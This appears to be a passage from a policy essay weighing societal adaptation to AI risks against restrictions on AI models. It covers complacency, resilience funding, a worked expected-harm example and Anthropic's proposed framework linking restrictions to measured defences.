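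The objection applies strongly to AI. A company that opposes a law can tell legislators that new defences have made it unnecessary, and this may persuade them even if no voter has heard of the defences. A finance ministry may prefer a modest grant for cybersecurity to a new regulator that would cost money every year. The climate experiments are therefore reassuring about ordinary people but provide little evidence about lobbyists or ministers.

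### Complement or replacement

Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as an addition to restriction. Their main worry about their paper is that readers might take it as a call to put less effort into restriction, and they warn that successful adaptation should not free developers to make risky decisions. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* likewise describes adaptation as a backup for when a model's safeguards fail.

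Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, come closer to treating adaptation and restriction as rivals. They reject "nonproliferation", meaning limits on the number of people who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. Like Toner, they expect enforcement to become more draconian as powerful AI gets cheaper. They also think concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure, because a flaw in one widely used model can expose every organisation that relies on it.

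Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restriction can cause complacency too, because relying on nonproliferation draws attention away from the defences that would still work after a model leaked. A government that believes it has contained a dangerous capability may see no reason to prepare hospitals for it. This is as plausible as the fear that adaptation weakens restriction, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure how large the effect is either.

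They support some regulation, including transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reporting of harmful incidents. They expect these "no regret" policies to help however AI develops. Other measures, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing those cautiously and being ready to change course.

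The strength of this argument depends on whether defenders can keep up. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that tools for finding software flaws tended to favour defenders. A year later, British officials were warning that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders, which is a reason to doubt that defence will win without help. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published later by the Knight First Amendment Institute, accepts that attackers can use AI without waiting for large organisations to adopt it. Hospitals, however, often wait years for new defences.

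Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn, researchers at Georgetown University, go further in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026). They argue that controls on Anthropic's models can only be temporary, because other companies soon catch up and some publish their models. In their view, "the only long-term solution is to invest in defense". But a temporary restriction can still lengthen Toner's adaptation buffer. If defences take two years to build and a restriction delays a dangerous capability by one, the period of greatest exposure falls from two years to one. Ji and Lohn also report that the US government has cut the resources of its own cybersecurity agency, so investment in defence may not last either.

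### Resilience as an excuse

Some critics fear that people will adapt to AI instead of deciding what they want from it. An essay in Imagining the Digital Future's *Resilience in the AI era takes two forms* argues that each small adjustment can seem tolerable until people find themselves in a world "that no one explicitly chose". The essay is mainly about individuals who lose the habit of questioning the system they live in, and it does not accuse any government of using resilience as an excuse, but its argument also applies to policy. A school may be sensible to train pupils to spot deepfakes, and a bank to stop trusting voices on the telephone, while nobody asks whether the tools that made these changes necessary should be on sale.

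One reply is that preparation can make a danger harder to ignore, as the sea wall might. In the Norwegian study, the adaptation video increased farmers' concern about the local effects of climate change. A drill for a week-long power cut may likewise remind a city's residents that AI-assisted attacks on the grid are a real possibility. This reply applies only to preparation that people can see, which excludes measures such as software updates that install themselves overnight.

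Adaptation also depends on restriction. Anthropic (2026), in a policy proposal called *Advanced AI Framework*, points out that stockpiles, disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure take years to build. A minister who says that society will adapt is therefore relying on something to hold back the danger until those defenses are ready. This is a good argument against using resilience as an excuse not to restrict AI, but it may not persuade the minister.

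### What follows if the defences do not work

Political complacency is most dangerous when defences are weak. Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, but software that detects AI-generated content is not, and there is little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against AI. Which measures work also depends on a community's language, wealth and location.

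Resilience is also short of money. Britain's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in seed grants for protecting society's systems. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes this will fund. By comparison, OpenAI's Stargate project alone has pledges of $500 billion for computing infrastructure over four years. Bengio and colleagues explain that the benefits of resilience are spread across society, so each company or agency has too little reason to pay for it.

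A hypothetical example shows why the quality of the defences matters so much. Suppose AI misuse would cause 100 units of harm a year, and a proposed law would halve that. The law has a 60% chance of passing, so expected harm is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 100 = 70. A government then announces an adaptation programme, which lowers the law's chance of passing to 50%.

| Share of harm the programme prevents | Expected harm if the law's chance stays at 60% | Expected harm if the chance falls to 50% | Offset |
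|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42 | 45 | 11% |
| 10% | 63 | 67.5 | 64% |
| None | 70 | 75 | No benefit to lose, and harm rises by 5 |

The programme that prevents 40% of the harm would reduce expected harm even if it made the law certain to fail, because harm would then be 60. The programme that prevents 10% increases expected harm if the law's chance of success falls below about 44%. A programme that prevents nothing increases expected harm if it reduces support for the law at all. Testing the defences can show which row of the table a country is in, so it is useful politically as well as technically.

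### Justified relaxation and complacency

Sometimes people should support a law less once they are better protected. Suppose the law in the example also deprives society of benefits worth 40 a year by keeping useful models from researchers and businesses. Without adaptation, the law prevents harm of 50, so it is worth having. With a programme that prevents 40% of the harm, only 60 remains, and the law would prevent 30 of that, which is less than the 40 society loses. A voter who then stops supporting the law is not being complacent, even though harm is higher without it.

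If the programme prevents only 10% of the harm, the law still prevents 45 and is worth keeping. A voter who stops supporting it after being wrongly told that the programme prevents 40% has made a serious mistake. Complacency means relaxing a restriction because of protection that does not exist or that protects against something else. For example, phishing filters are no reason to relax a rule about models that could help someone make a biological virus.

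The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses, which mattered in the town where only half the residents had a fraud filter. If the adaptation programme had not reached poor towns, their residents could reasonably object to repealing a law that protected them.

Averages can also mislead because attackers look for gaps. If nine of the ten companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, a report might describe screening as 90% complete, but a determined attacker can order from the tenth.

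### Using measured resilience in a restriction

Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches. Its first part would apply to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, publish the results and let independent evaluators check them. The framework also sets out ways a government agency could block unsafe models, going to court if necessary.

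The second part of Anthropic's proposal covers society's defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling respirators and sending engineers to water utilities that can't afford their own. Anthropic admits that plans for resilience to loss of control are less mature. A country with excellent biological and cyber defences would therefore still have little reason to relax its rules on loss of control. As an AI developer, Anthropic has an interest in how strict the rules are, but its proposal does not offer the second part as a substitute for the first.

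It also leaves open how progress on the second part should affect the first. Measured resilience could change how strict some rules are, while other rules stay fixed. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is, what resources it has for coping and how well it could change. Organisations could use these indicators, alongside tests of the model itself, to decide how much risk to accept from a model.

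Bengio and colleagues reproduce a World Economic Forum survey that asked 409 people in 57 countries how prepared they thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The survey measures confidence, which complacency would increase, so Ji and Lohn's priorities would make better indicators: how exposed systems are, how they perform under attack and how quickly they recover.

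Suppose a government limits access to any model that can break into water utilities without human help, until 80% of utilities pass a surprise drill. If 90% report being ready but only 40% pass, the limit stays. When 80% pass, the government can allow wider access in stages, starting with forms of access that it can withdraw, and tighten the limit again if later drills go badly. It would also have to look at the utilities that failed, because attackers will look for them.

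Developers should still have to protect their models from theft, test them and report serious incidents, however well the drills go. The government needs the test results and incident reports to know what attacks utilities must withstand. Without them, a utility could pass a drill based on last year's attacks and still be vulnerable to this year's models.
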